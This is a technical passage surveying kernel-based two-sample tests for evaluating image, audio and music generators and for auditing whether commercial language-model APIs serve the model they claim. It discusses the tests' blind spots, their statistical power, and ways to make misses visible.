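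KAD's kernel is less sensitive to duplicates than the narrow one because it gives typical pairs a much higher similarity. Two outputs at the median distance score 0.61 under KAD's kernel and 0.00005 under the narrow one, while duplicates score 1 under both. In a sample of 780, which has about 304,000 pairs, some 70 duplicate pairs contribute about 0.0002 to the average similarity. That is negligible next to 0.61 but several times the narrow kernel's value for a typical pair.

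Refilling the gap with unused outputs from the same collection removed this confound. The results then varied widely:

| Embeddings | KAD's kernel | KID's kernel | Narrow Gaussian | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLaMP 2 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| VGGish | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| PANNs | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

So a claim that narrow kernels detect dropped modes holds for some encoders and fails for others.

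A generator that copies its reference data lowers the distance, because the copies make the two samples more similar. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski replaced 10% of one sample with copies from the other, the narrow kernel's statistic fell by 6 to 8 standard deviations, while the statistic for KAD's kernel changed by less than one. A permutation test rejects only when the distance is unusually large, and MMDAgg rejected in 5 of 360 runs of this experiment.

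### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen started with 512 images of random pixels and adjusted them by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings matched those of a reference set from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The resulting images look like coloured noise, but they received an FID of 24.7, which is better than the 58.6 received by a fresh set of 512 real ImageNet photographs.

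The real photographs score so badly because 512 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, so the estimates from two real samples differ a good deal by chance. The noise images avoid this problem because Chen fitted them to the reference sample itself, including its chance errors.

KID did not separate the two sets either. It was about 0.00001 for the real photographs and −0.00005 for the noise, although Chen had not tried to match third moments. The Inception embeddings still contained evidence of the difference. ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), a score that Chen proposes and computes from the same embeddings, was 0.86 for the photographs and 17.2 for the noise, where higher values mean a larger departure. None of 499 random relabellings gave a value as high as 17.2, but Chen acknowledges that this does not provide a valid p-value because the noise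 images were not independent of the reference.

A second experiment avoids fitting to a particular sample. Chen constructed a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as CIFAR-10 embeddings, then drew new samples from it. With 2,000 samples per side, FID was 24.5 for the two-cluster distribution and 24.3 for real images. With 25,000, it was 2.00 and 1.99. FID compares only the mean and covariance, so no amount of data can make it detect this difference.

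### Has the generator lost variety or gained too much?

Swapping the two samples leaves MMD unchanged, so it can't show whether the generated outputs vary less or more than the real ones. ZID can show this because it uses both the MMD estimate and Chen's second statistic, which is the difference between the two within-sample similarities. It computes both with a wide and a narrow Gaussian kernel, and computes a similar pair from the ranks of nearby neighbours. It then combines the six standardized values into one score and gets the p-value from a permutation test on that score.

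The signs of the three differences give the direction. A negative sign means the generated outputs resemble one another more than the real ones do, which suggests the model has lost variety. ZID assigns a direction only if the differences are jointly significant and all the large ones have the same sign.

Chen tested this readout on DiT-XL/2, an image generator with adjustable guidance strength. Stronger guidance makes each image follow its class label more closely but reduces variety across images. The table shows the results for one ImageNet class, with 500 real and 500 generated images. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

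| Guidance strength | KID | Precision | Recall | ZID's signed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0149 | 0.65 | 0.81 | +41 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.89 | 0.64 | −50 |
| 4 | 0.0121 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −100 |
| 8 | 0.0216 | 0.70 | 0.07 | −148 |

KID is similar at strengths 1 and 4, even though the generator's outputs are too scattered at 1 and too alike at 4. In all six classes Chen tried, the signed readout was positive at strength 1 and negative at the other three strengths. A second generator, SiT-XL/2, showed the same pattern, except that one class had no assigned direction at strength 2.

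The differences sometimes have conflicting signs, so they give no single direction. ZID reported such a conflict for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with 15 or 25 sampling steps. The signs also conflicted for the noise images, which were more alike than real photographs under the wide kernel and less alike under the narrow one.

These sweeps also show that KID responds to lost variety in real generators. Chen used StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator, and varied its truncation setting, which restricts the random input to typical values. As Chen tightened truncation from 0.9 to 0.7 and then 0.5, KID measured against the generator's untruncated outputs rose from 0.0012 to 0.015 and then 0.046. A likely reason is that truncation moves the average embedding as well as shrinking the spread. In a similar sweep with the generator BigGAN, the part of ZID that resembles MMD also rose strongly, although shrinking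 the spread alone would hardly affect that part in high dimension.

### When the encoder is at fault

Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, a text-to-image generator. One ran all its refinement steps and the other stopped early, which lowered the quality of its images. For each of 1,633 prompts, the researchers generated one image with each version and showed the pair to three people.

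| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by a majority of raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower scores are better, so FID and KID rank the two versions in the wrong order, while CMMD ranks them correctly. In another experiment, Jayasumana and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the tokens that encode each image, then decoded the tokens back into images. FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, but CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

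CMMD differs from KID in both encoder and kernel, and the comparison did not vary them separately. The encoder is the more likely reason for CMMD's better ranking. CLIP embeddings are usually scaled to unit length. No two are then more than 2 apart, so a kernel with σ = 10 gives every pair a similarity of at least 0.98. By the wide-bandwidth expansion, CMMD is then close to ten times the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. If the means are equal, a difference in covariance could add at most about 0.1 to the reported value, and usually far less. Although the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, CMMD would depend almost entirely on means at this bandwidth. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did not test CMMD.

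Chung and colleagues found that KAD agreed with human ratings better than the audio version of FID did, with every encoder they compared. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski cite a 2026 study of sound compression that found the opposite. Either way, agreement with listeners doesn't show whether a score detects a given difference.

A score that gets worse as images improve hasn't necessarily missed anything. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 refinement steps, and compared them with six sets of real images. More steps generally improved quality, as measured by a model trained to predict human preferences. FID also improved when the reference was a set of faces, but got worse for three varied collections, including ImageNet.

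For the varied collections, FID followed recall more closely than precision. Sharper images that cover less of the reference set match its distribution less closely, so a higher distance can be correct. The dependence on the reference set remained when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID, and when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a newer encoder. So even with a better encoder or kernel, a distance between distributions doesn't measure image quality.

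### How much do the misses matter for real generators?

Every real generator that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested was easy to distinguish from its data. Their ten comparisons covered written-music models, the audio generators MusicGen and Stable Audio, and an image diffusion model. Pairing these comparisons with encoders gave twelve combinations, each tested with 780 outputs per side. Tests using KID's kernel, KAD's kernel and MMDAgg detected the difference in all 20 runs of every combination, and the narrow Gaussian did so in all but one. In the four spaces where they also measured the scores, the gap between model and data moved KID and KAD by 48 to 744 standard deviations.

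Aria, a piano model, was the exception. The experimenters compared its continuations with the original pieces, and the test with the narrow kernel detected no difference in any of 20 runs. Both samples contained the same opening passages, which may have made some pairs across the two samples unusually close, as copying would.

So the default kernels are sensitive enough to show that these generators differ from their data. McCarty's earlier test on faces missed a visible difference, but it applied a kernel to raw pixels without an encoder. What the default kernels miss matters more when two models are similar, when samples are small, or when someone wants to know what kind of difference a score reflects.

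Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted each sample's mean before testing. In 50 comparisons of a written-music transformer's output with its training data, the test then never detected a difference with KID's kernel, but did in 25 with KAD's kernel and in all 50 with the narrow Gaussian. This suggests that the default scores mostly reflect a shift in the mean for that model. For another music model, FolkRNN, the test still detected a difference every time with all the kernels. These counts don't properly measure the test's power, because shuffling the labels reintroduces small differences in the means that the subtraction had removed from the original split.

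The failures in these experiments come from kernels that compare only a limited set of moments, from noisy estimates and from unsuitable encoders. None of the experiments shows probability escaping to infinity. A contraction pulls embeddings inwards, a rotation keeps each one at the same distance from the mean, and dropping a mode removes outputs without sending others far away. Making the metric complete would therefore not by itself correct the failures.

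The choice of kernel can also reverse a ranking. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared MusicGen and Stable Audio with the same collection of real music, using VGGish embeddings and 20 random subsamples. Stable Audio scored closer to the real music in 19 subsamples with KAD's kernel and in 18 with KID's. With the narrow Gaussian kernel, MusicGen scored closer in all 20. When they used PANNs embeddings instead, Stable Audio scored closer every time with both default kernels, while the narrow kernel gave an even split. These results don't show which ranking is correct.

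## Can kernel tests miss changes in what a language model writes?

A kernel can compare texts directly, without an encoder to turn them into vectors first. Such kernels usually count matches between two strings of tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a language model's answers. A test with such a kernel can miss a change, depending on what counts as a match, which prompts are used, and how much of each answer the tester keeps.

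### Three kernels on strings

Gao and colleagues compared three kernels:

- **Exact match** equals 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise.
- **All substrings** takes every possible run of consecutive tokens, multiplies its number of occurrences in one answer by its number in the other, and adds up the products.
- **Hamming** counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Padding with a special token brings shorter answers up to a fixed length.

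The first two are characteristic, but the Hamming kernel is not. Two models with two-token answers show this. Model P writes AA or BB, each half the time, and model Q writes AB or BA, each half the time, so they never give the same answer.

Two independent answers from P are identical half of the time, which gives 2 matches, and otherwise differ at both positions, which gives 0, so they average 1 match. Two independent answers from Q also average 1. An answer from P and an answer from Q always match at exactly one position, so their average is 1 too. The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.

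| Kernel | Average within P | Average within Q | Average across | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All substrings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Hamming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the Hamming kernel, a model's mean embedding is just a list of how often each token appears at each position. Both models have A in the first position half the time and in the second position half the time, so their lists are the same.

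### What kind of lost variety does this hide?

Token frequencies at single positions don't show how tokens combine. Suppose a healthy model chooses A or B independently at each of 50 positions, so it can write about 10¹⁵ different answers. A collapsed model that writes only fifty A's or fifty B's, with equal probability, has the same frequencies. The Hamming MMD between the two models is therefore zero, and a permutation test on large samples of equal size would reject at about its false-alarm rate.

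Every model has a collapsed counterpart of this kind. For each answer, the collapsed model draws one random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick the token at every position, so that each token appears at each position as often as it does in the original model's answers. If each of 50 positions has 10 possible tokens, the choice at each position changes at most nine times as the random number goes from 0 to 1. The collapsed model can therefore write at most 50 × 9 + 1 = 451 different answers, while the original might write 10⁵⁰.

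Most of those 451 answers would be nonsense, so no real model collapses in exactly this way. More realistically, a model that used to combine several openings with several endings might start pairing each opening with only one ending. If the openings are equally long and each opening and ending is as common as before, the Hamming MMD is zero.

The kernel does respond to a loss of variety that changes the frequencies themselves. The test flagged the Llama-3 8B model served by the company Perplexity. Gao and colleagues show three of that model's continuations of a passage about a book of interviews. All three give the same publisher and year, while the continuations from Meta's own weights vary.

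An exponential version of the kernel, exp(−number of mismatches), removes the blind spot because it multiplies the positions' contributions instead of adding them. It gives a squared MMD of 0.40 between P and Q. But two fifty-token answers that differ at 40 positions have a similarity of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so on long answers this kernel behaves much like an exact-match kernel.

### Strings of any length

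If answers can have any length, a string kernel needs a further guarantee that the maximum mean discrepancy can't shrink to zero while probability keeps moving to longer and longer strings. Amin, Weinstein and Marks worked on such guarantees for biological sequences in 2023, using kernels with discrete masses. A kernel has discrete masses if, for every string s, its function space contains the function that is 1 at s and 0 at every other string.

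The expected value of that function is the probability that a model writes s. If c(s) is the function's norm, the definition of MMD gives

|P(s) − Q(s)| ≤ c(s) · MMD(P, Q)

An MMD of zero therefore means that the two models write every string with the same probability. The inequality also rules out escape when the reference is fixed. Some finite set of strings holds 99% of the reference's probability. If the MMD between a sequence of models and the reference falls to zero, the probability of each string in that set approaches its probability under the reference, so the models eventually put nearly 99% of their probability on that set.

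Glaser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models*, test models that design proteins, whose sequences vary in length. They require a universal kernel on such sequences to be sure of detecting every mismatch, and they cite 2023 work by Amin and others showing that many sequence kernels are universal. A tester can also tilt a kernel by length, which means multiplying it by two factors, one for each string, that depend on the strings' lengths. A tilt preserves discrete masses as long as the factor is never zero, but it changes the weight of each length, because halving the factor for a string s doubles c(s).

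The exponential Hamming kernel has discrete masses even without a tilt, but with a large vocabulary, c(s) is about 100,000 for a fifty-token answer. An MMD of 0.001 then does not limit how much the two models can differ in the probability they give any such answer.

Most tests of language models avoid the problem by capping the length of answers, which leaves only finitely many possible answers. But these tests miss any difference that appears only after the cap. Gao and colleagues cut answers at 50 tokens for continuations of Wikipedia passages and at 250 for coding and chat. If two models' first 50 tokens have the same distribution but their conclusions differ, no kernel can distinguish their answers once they are cut at 50 tokens. That cap also reduces answers of 60 and 60,000 tokens to the same length. A cap can therefore hide a late refusal, a wrong final result or an endless loop.

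### Model Equality Testing

In Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, the tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test. The kernel compares only answers to the same prompt. The main simulations used 25 prompts, each the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The altered models either stored their weights with fewer bits (quantization) or added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that identifies the text as the provider's.

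The test with the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% at this sample size. It beat the tests with the exact-match and all-substrings kernels, although both kernels are characteristic, and two classical tests that compare how often each complete answer occurs.

The exact-match kernel does badly here because so few pairs of answers are likely to be identical. Ten answers to each of 25 prompts give 1,125 pairs of answers to the same prompt within each sample. If every prompt had 10,000 equally likely answers, the expected number of identical pairs among them would be 0.11. If no two answers are identical, the exact-match statistic is zero for every shuffle of the labels, so the test can't reject the null hypothesis. The Hamming kernel makes up to fifty comparisons per pair. At small sample sizes, a kernel that compares the right features with little noise can be more useful than one that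 would detect every difference with unlimited data.

The result reversed when the alteration was storing weights with 16 bits instead of 32. This changes a model very little, and the Hamming test rarely detected it with ten answers per prompt. As Gao and colleagues increased the sample to 100 answers per prompt, other tests reached full power, but the Hamming test improved only slowly. They conclude that the two versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel hardly captures.

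The median also covers a wide spread between models. The table gives the Hamming test's power with ten answers per prompt, for a test with a false alarm rate of about 5%:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

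The 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B passes the test 94% of the time, so a pass is no evidence that the service uses full precision.

The audit of commercial services used stricter rules. Gao and colleagues counted a service as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They tested at the 1% level, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged a service if at least half of the tests found a difference. The audit flagged 11 of the 31 services. These rules reduce the tests' power. So does comparing answers character by character, which the audit had to do because services often return text without showing how it was split into tokens. Some of the other 20 services may therefore have smaller changes that the tests missed.

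A test that detects a change well may still use a distance that is a poor measure of how closely models are related. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) used this Hamming distance to rank candidate parents for 22 models. Each model had a documented parent, from which it had been made by further training or similar steps. The true parent ranked first for 14 of the models. Their own method, which compares how answer probabilities change when a question is reworded, ranked it first for all 22.

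### Tests that use only the first token

Later methods are much cheaper because they request a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the log-probabilities that some services return with each token, which carry far more information than the token itself. Estimating a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 sampled tokens, whereas a log-probability gives the value directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by the servers.

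Log-probability tracking sends the one-letter prompt "x" ten times on each of two occasions. It averages the log-probability of each candidate token, adds up the absolute differences between the occasions, and compares the total with the totals it gets after shuffling the occasion labels. The paper's benchmark contains 290 altered versions of five models, some changed by only one step of further training. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and Model Equality Testing reached 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

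However, only 23% of the services on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that uses only the tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among its candidate tokens, and near zero the model picks the top-scoring token almost every time. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change to the model raises the score of one by 0.01. That token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001, where a few samples are enough to detect the change.

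The tester first sends short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first token varies. The comparison uses five of these prompts, with 50 reference answers and three new answers to each, and averages the total variation distance over the prompts. Total variation is usable here because one-token answers repeat. Three new answers to a single prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, all three answers are the same token a quarter of the time, which looks like a change.

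This test reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

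Neither method can tell apart models P and Q, introduced at the start of this section, because both models start with A half of the time. The methods rely on the observation that retraining or compressing a model changes nearly all of its weights and so affects the first token too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that a provider could instead shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged. The border-input test runs at temperature zero, so it gives no direct evidence of how varied the answers are at ordinary settings. Some services also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which can make the first token unavailable.

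### A different prompt or a different model?

Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's prompt, which changes the text a model writes without changing the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, argue that text-based tests then wrongly flag honest providers as having swapped models. They instead use an MMD with the exact-match kernel to compare which tools models choose. Each of 20 prompts offers several tools that would do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and the tester records the model's choice 50 times per prompt. This kernel was weak on whole texts because they rarely matched, but identical answers are common when each prompt has only a few possible choices.

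The test separated all 630 pairs of different models in a set of 36 and never rejected when a model was compared with itself. Wang and colleagues then added three system messages to five unchanged models: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The tool-choice test rejected in 1 of the 15 cases and Model Equality Testing in 10. Model Equality Testing rejected for three of the five models when the added message was a single space.

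Wang and colleagues call these rejections false positives, which is right if the question is whether the provider swapped the model. But an added instruction can change the output customers receive, and someone checking for that change may want the test to reject. The tool-choice test is robust because it discards the text, so a model that chose the same tools but wrote duller, more repetitive or more harmful prose would pass.

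The test can also miss partial substitution, because the MMD is proportional to the share of requests the other model answers. In the experiments, the test no longer rejected when GPT-4o-mini answered half of the requests meant for GPT-4o, or when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of those meant for GPT-5.4. This proportionality holds for any kernel, so text kernels have the same weakness.

On nine real services, Model Equality Testing accepted one and the tool-choice test accepted seven. Nobody outside the providers knows which services had swapped their models, so these numbers don't show which test was right.

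### Adding up evidence over time

Monitoring a model involves repeated tests, which need a correction because false alarms accumulate. A test at the 5% level that runs every hour on an unchanged model gives an average of 1.2 false alarms a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines successive results using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed, so large values are evidence of change.

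One formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√p), which gives 1.58 for a p-value of 0.1. If each e-value averages at most 1 given all the earlier results, the tester can multiply them and stop as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Seven p-values of 0.1 in a row, none of them significant alone, give a product of about 25, which is enough to stop.

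Leshin and colleagues compare embedded answers by energy distance and sum the distances over a fixed set of prompts. Each measurement, or fingerprint, takes 800 requests of a few tokens each. The monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline until it declares a change. An unusual baseline therefore affects every comparison, so the simple multiplication rule may not be valid.

In validation experiments, changes of model family, model version, serving software and numerical precision all triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. Of the five changes, only this one was meant to alter how much the answers vary without changing the model. Gao and colleagues found temperature changes easy to detect, so the delay may be due to the small size of the change or the use of short, embedded answers.

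A monitor of this kind also can't determine whether a change matters. When one reported a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that a hardware failure had forced it to switch suppliers. At another provider, nearly every fingerprint of one model triggered an alarm.

### Can a test show that a model has lost variety?

Most of these methods were built to detect any change. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring variety in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, using something other than the MMD. They compared texts by seven models with human texts of five kinds, using 600 texts per sample. They counted 67 linguistic features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and nominalizations, and applied a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth to the counts.

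Every model was further from the human texts than two human samples typically are from each other. A model could be that far away because it varies too little, varies too much or differs on average, so Nieth and colleagues also added up the variances of the 67 features. The models tended to vary less than people in academic writing, instructions, fiction and news, although two models were within the human range for academic writing. In conversation, the models varied more than people.

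They suggest that training a model to reduce this MMD would discourage mode collapse. It might, but an MMD at the median bandwidth often depends mainly on averages, so training could lower it a lot without restoring much variety. The design also measures variety only across prompts, because each text came from a different prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still have a normal variance on this measure.

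Nearest-neighbour tests respond to spread differently. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools a reference sample with a second sample and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. If each sample has 250 points and both come from the same distribution, the expected count is about 125. The test rejects if the count is unusually high.

In simulations with normal distributions, MMD detected shifts of the mean better than the nearest-neighbour test did, but the nearest-neighbour test was better when the second sample was more spread out. The nearest-neighbour test also separated human abstracts from GPT-4 abstracts after an encoder had turned both into vectors. Its standard p-value formula was unreliable on these embeddings, so Zakharov and colleagues had to shuffle the labels to control false alarms.

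They simulated only increases in spread, and the test can miss decreases. Suppose human texts are the reference and follow a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, while a collapsed model's texts have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The average squared distance is 1,536 between two human texts but only about 1,260 between a human text and a model text. Almost every human text then has a model text as its nearest neighbour, so the count falls to nearly zero. Because the test rejects only high counts, it would miss the collapse. If the model's texts were the reference instead, the count would be close to 250 and the test would reject.

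### Every result depends on the prompts

A test can only compare answers to prompts that someone has sent. When the kernel compares only answers to the same prompt and all prompts are equally common, the squared MMD is proportional to the average of the squared MMDs for each prompt. If a change affects one prompt in 25, the squared MMD is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the change affected all of them equally. The noise stays about the same, so the test needs about 25 times as many answers per prompt to detect the change.

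If a change affects none of the prompts in a test, sampling more answers to them doesn't help detect it. For example, if a change affects 1% of customers' requests, a random selection of 25 requests will include none of the affected ones 78% of the time. A sample of answers to a single prompt can miss rare answers in the same way.

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, whether a service passed could depend on the prompts. Three of the 11 services they flagged passed on Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding or chat prompts. One of these, Amazon's version of Llama-3 8B, failed only on chat prompts.

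Some evidence suggests that the choice of prompt often matters little. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B further on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the AUC for the shortest prompt was only about 0.01 lower than for the longest. But these experiments changed the weights, which affects answers to all kinds of prompt. A filter that intercepts only requests about certain topics, or a rule that sends only difficult questions to another model, can leave the answers to every other prompt unchanged.

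A provider can also adapt a model to known test prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 prompts. The test found no difference between the models on those prompts (p = 1.00) but detected one on 12 new prompts (p = 0.013).

When the number of requests is limited, using more prompts means getting fewer answers to each. Wang and colleagues' test distinguished 69% of model pairs with 60 prompts and five answers to each, but 97% with five prompts and 50 answers to each, which took fewer requests in total. Using only a few prompts therefore works well for detecting a complete swap of the model, but it makes a change confined to certain topics easier to miss.

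Glaser and colleagues' method can cover more prompts. Their kernel multiplies the similarity of two answers by the similarity of their prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues' kernel gives different prompts a similarity of zero. The test can therefore combine evidence from answers to similar prompts, and it needs only one answer per prompt from each side. With suitable kernels, the distance is zero only if the two sides have the same distribution of answers for almost every prompt from the distribution that supplied the test prompts. The test does not cover prompts that this distribution never produces.

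## How can an evaluation be set up so that a miss becomes visible?

Medical researchers who have too few patients in a control group sometimes add control patients from an earlier trial. A common rule is to test whether the two control groups differ and to merge them if the test finds no difference. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026) explain in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* that the test has little power when the control group is small, so researchers merge groups that differ.

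A result of p = 0.4 supports the conclusion that a model's new version behaves like the old one only if the test would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. A team can measure how likely the test is to detect such a difference.

### Planting known changes

The procedure needs only a pool of reference outputs, such as real photographs or the old version's answers:

1. Draw two separate samples at random from the pool, each as large as the samples in the real comparison.
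2. Apply one known change to one of them.
3. Run the test exactly as planned, with the same encoder, kernel, level and number of shuffles.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, and report how often the test detects the change.
5. Do the same with other changes, and once with no change at all.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski obtained their detection rates for image, audio and music scores this way, mostly with 20 runs per change. Twenty runs are enough to tell a strong test from a weak one, but not to estimate power precisely. If a test detects the change in 20 of 20 runs, its power is at least 86%, with 95% confidence, and 50 of 50 raises this bound to 94%. Detection in 10 of 20 runs is consistent with any power from 27% to 73%. Because all the draws come from one pool, these limits apply only to that pool.

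Runs in which nothing was changed can reveal mistakes in the set-up. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used the first half of a collection ordered by genre as the reference, and every test rejected in all 20 of these runs. With random splits, the tests rejected in 2 to 5 of 50 runs.

Some experiments changed the embeddings rather than the music or images themselves. This tests the kernel and the sample size, but it can't show which differences the encoder discards. Changing the raw outputs tests the encoder too, but gives less control over how the embeddings change. For example, nobody knows how to edit a thousand paragraphs so that their embeddings rotate but keep the same mean.

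### Testing with many kernels at once

Controls like these often show that one kernel misses a change that another detects. Testing with ten kernels, each at the 5% level, and reporting any rejection would catch more of these changes, but it would raise the false alarm rate to 40% if the tests were independent. Running each test at the 0.5% level brings that rate back to about 5% but reduces power. By the normal approximation used earlier, a kernel with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 46% at the 0.5% level, and it needs 37% more outputs to get back to 80%.

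That correction is stricter than necessary, because kernels with similar bandwidths tend to give false alarms on the same data. MMDAgg, which Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, measures the overlap and corrects only as much as it has to:

1. Shuffle the labels many times and compute every kernel's estimate for each shuffle. This gives each kernel a rejection threshold for any level.
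2. Shuffle again, independently. For a candidate level, count the shuffles in which at least one kernel exceeds its threshold.
3. Search by repeated halving for the largest candidate level at which that count stays within 5% of the shuffles.
4. Reject if any kernel's estimate for the original labels exceeds its threshold at that level.

The false alarm rate is at most 5% at any sample size. The analyst can also give some kernels more weight, which raises their share of that 5%. Schrab and colleagues tried up to 12,000 kernels and saw no loss of power from adding more.

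The main drawback is computing time. On one processor, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured 10 seconds per MMDAgg test with 780 outputs per sample and 24 minutes with 10,000. At the larger size, MMDAgg took about 16 times as long as a test with a single kernel. With B shuffles, no kernel's test can reject at a level below 1/(B + 1), so a few hundred shuffles may be too few for a long list of kernels. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), which compares several such tests, uses 1,999 for each of MMDAgg's two rounds.

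Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, avoid the second round by merging the kernels' estimates into one statistic:

FUSE = (1/λ) log [average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²ᵤ/√N)]

For each kernel, N is proportional to the average squared kernel value over all pairs of pooled outputs. Dividing by √N puts wide and narrow kernels on a comparable scale. The rest of the formula is a soft maximum, which stays close to the largest value but also rises when several kernels give large values. The resulting statistic needs only one ordinary permutation test.

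Biggs and colleagues also point out that the kernel may depend on the pooled outputs, as long as it ignores which sample each came from. Shuffling the labels then leaves the kernel unchanged, so the test stays valid. This justifies using the median heuristic or an encoder trained on the pooled outputs without labels.

A more ambitious approach is to train the kernel to separate the two samples. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) does this with a neural network, choosing its parameters to maximize an estimate of the test's power. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains that if the kernel were trained on the same outputs used in the test, it would fit chance patterns in them, and the test would far too often find a difference that doesn't exist. The usual remedy is to train on one part of the data and test on the rest, but the training part must be large enough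 to find a good kernel.

Splitting the data leaves fewer samples for the test. The ratio of the true squared MMD to the noise is proportional to the sample size, so a kernel trained on half of the data has to double that ratio to make up for the smaller test sample. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, proposed a way to use the full sample for both choosing the kernel and testing, and reported more power than with splitting. But Biggs and colleagues say that the method has low power in practice.

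Biggs and colleagues compared the approaches on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection whose makers tried to draw new photographs from the same distribution. Each test had 2,021 images from each collection:

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | 94% |
| MMDAgg | 88% |
| Learned deep kernel, trained on about half of the images | 74% |
| One kernel at the median bandwidth | 68% |

On galaxy photographs, however, the learned kernel had the highest power once the samples were larger.

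An aggregated test can detect only what at least one of its kernels detects. On Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10, MMDAgg detected Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's rotation in all 20 runs with its default mix of Gaussian and Laplace kernels, but in only 5 of 20 with Gaussian kernels alone. Even the default mix missed the loss of half a cluster when the loss barely moved the mean. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did not try MMD-FUSE or learned kernels, so it isn't known whether those would have detected that loss.

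### Testing for equivalence

The null hypothesis in the tests so far is that the distributions are equal. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least some tolerance θ. Rejecting it supports the claim the team wants to make, that the models are equivalent to within θ, and the 5% level now caps the chance of making that claim when it is false.

Liu and Gandy build such a test from the triangle inequality. The MMD between two models is at most the MMD between the two samples plus each sample's distance from the model that produced it. Liu and Gandy can't observe the last two distances, so they estimate how large these are likely to be by resampling each sample with replacement. They declare the models equivalent if the total is below θ. They also give a version based on a normal approximation, which has more power but leads to too many declarations of equivalence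 when θ is small.

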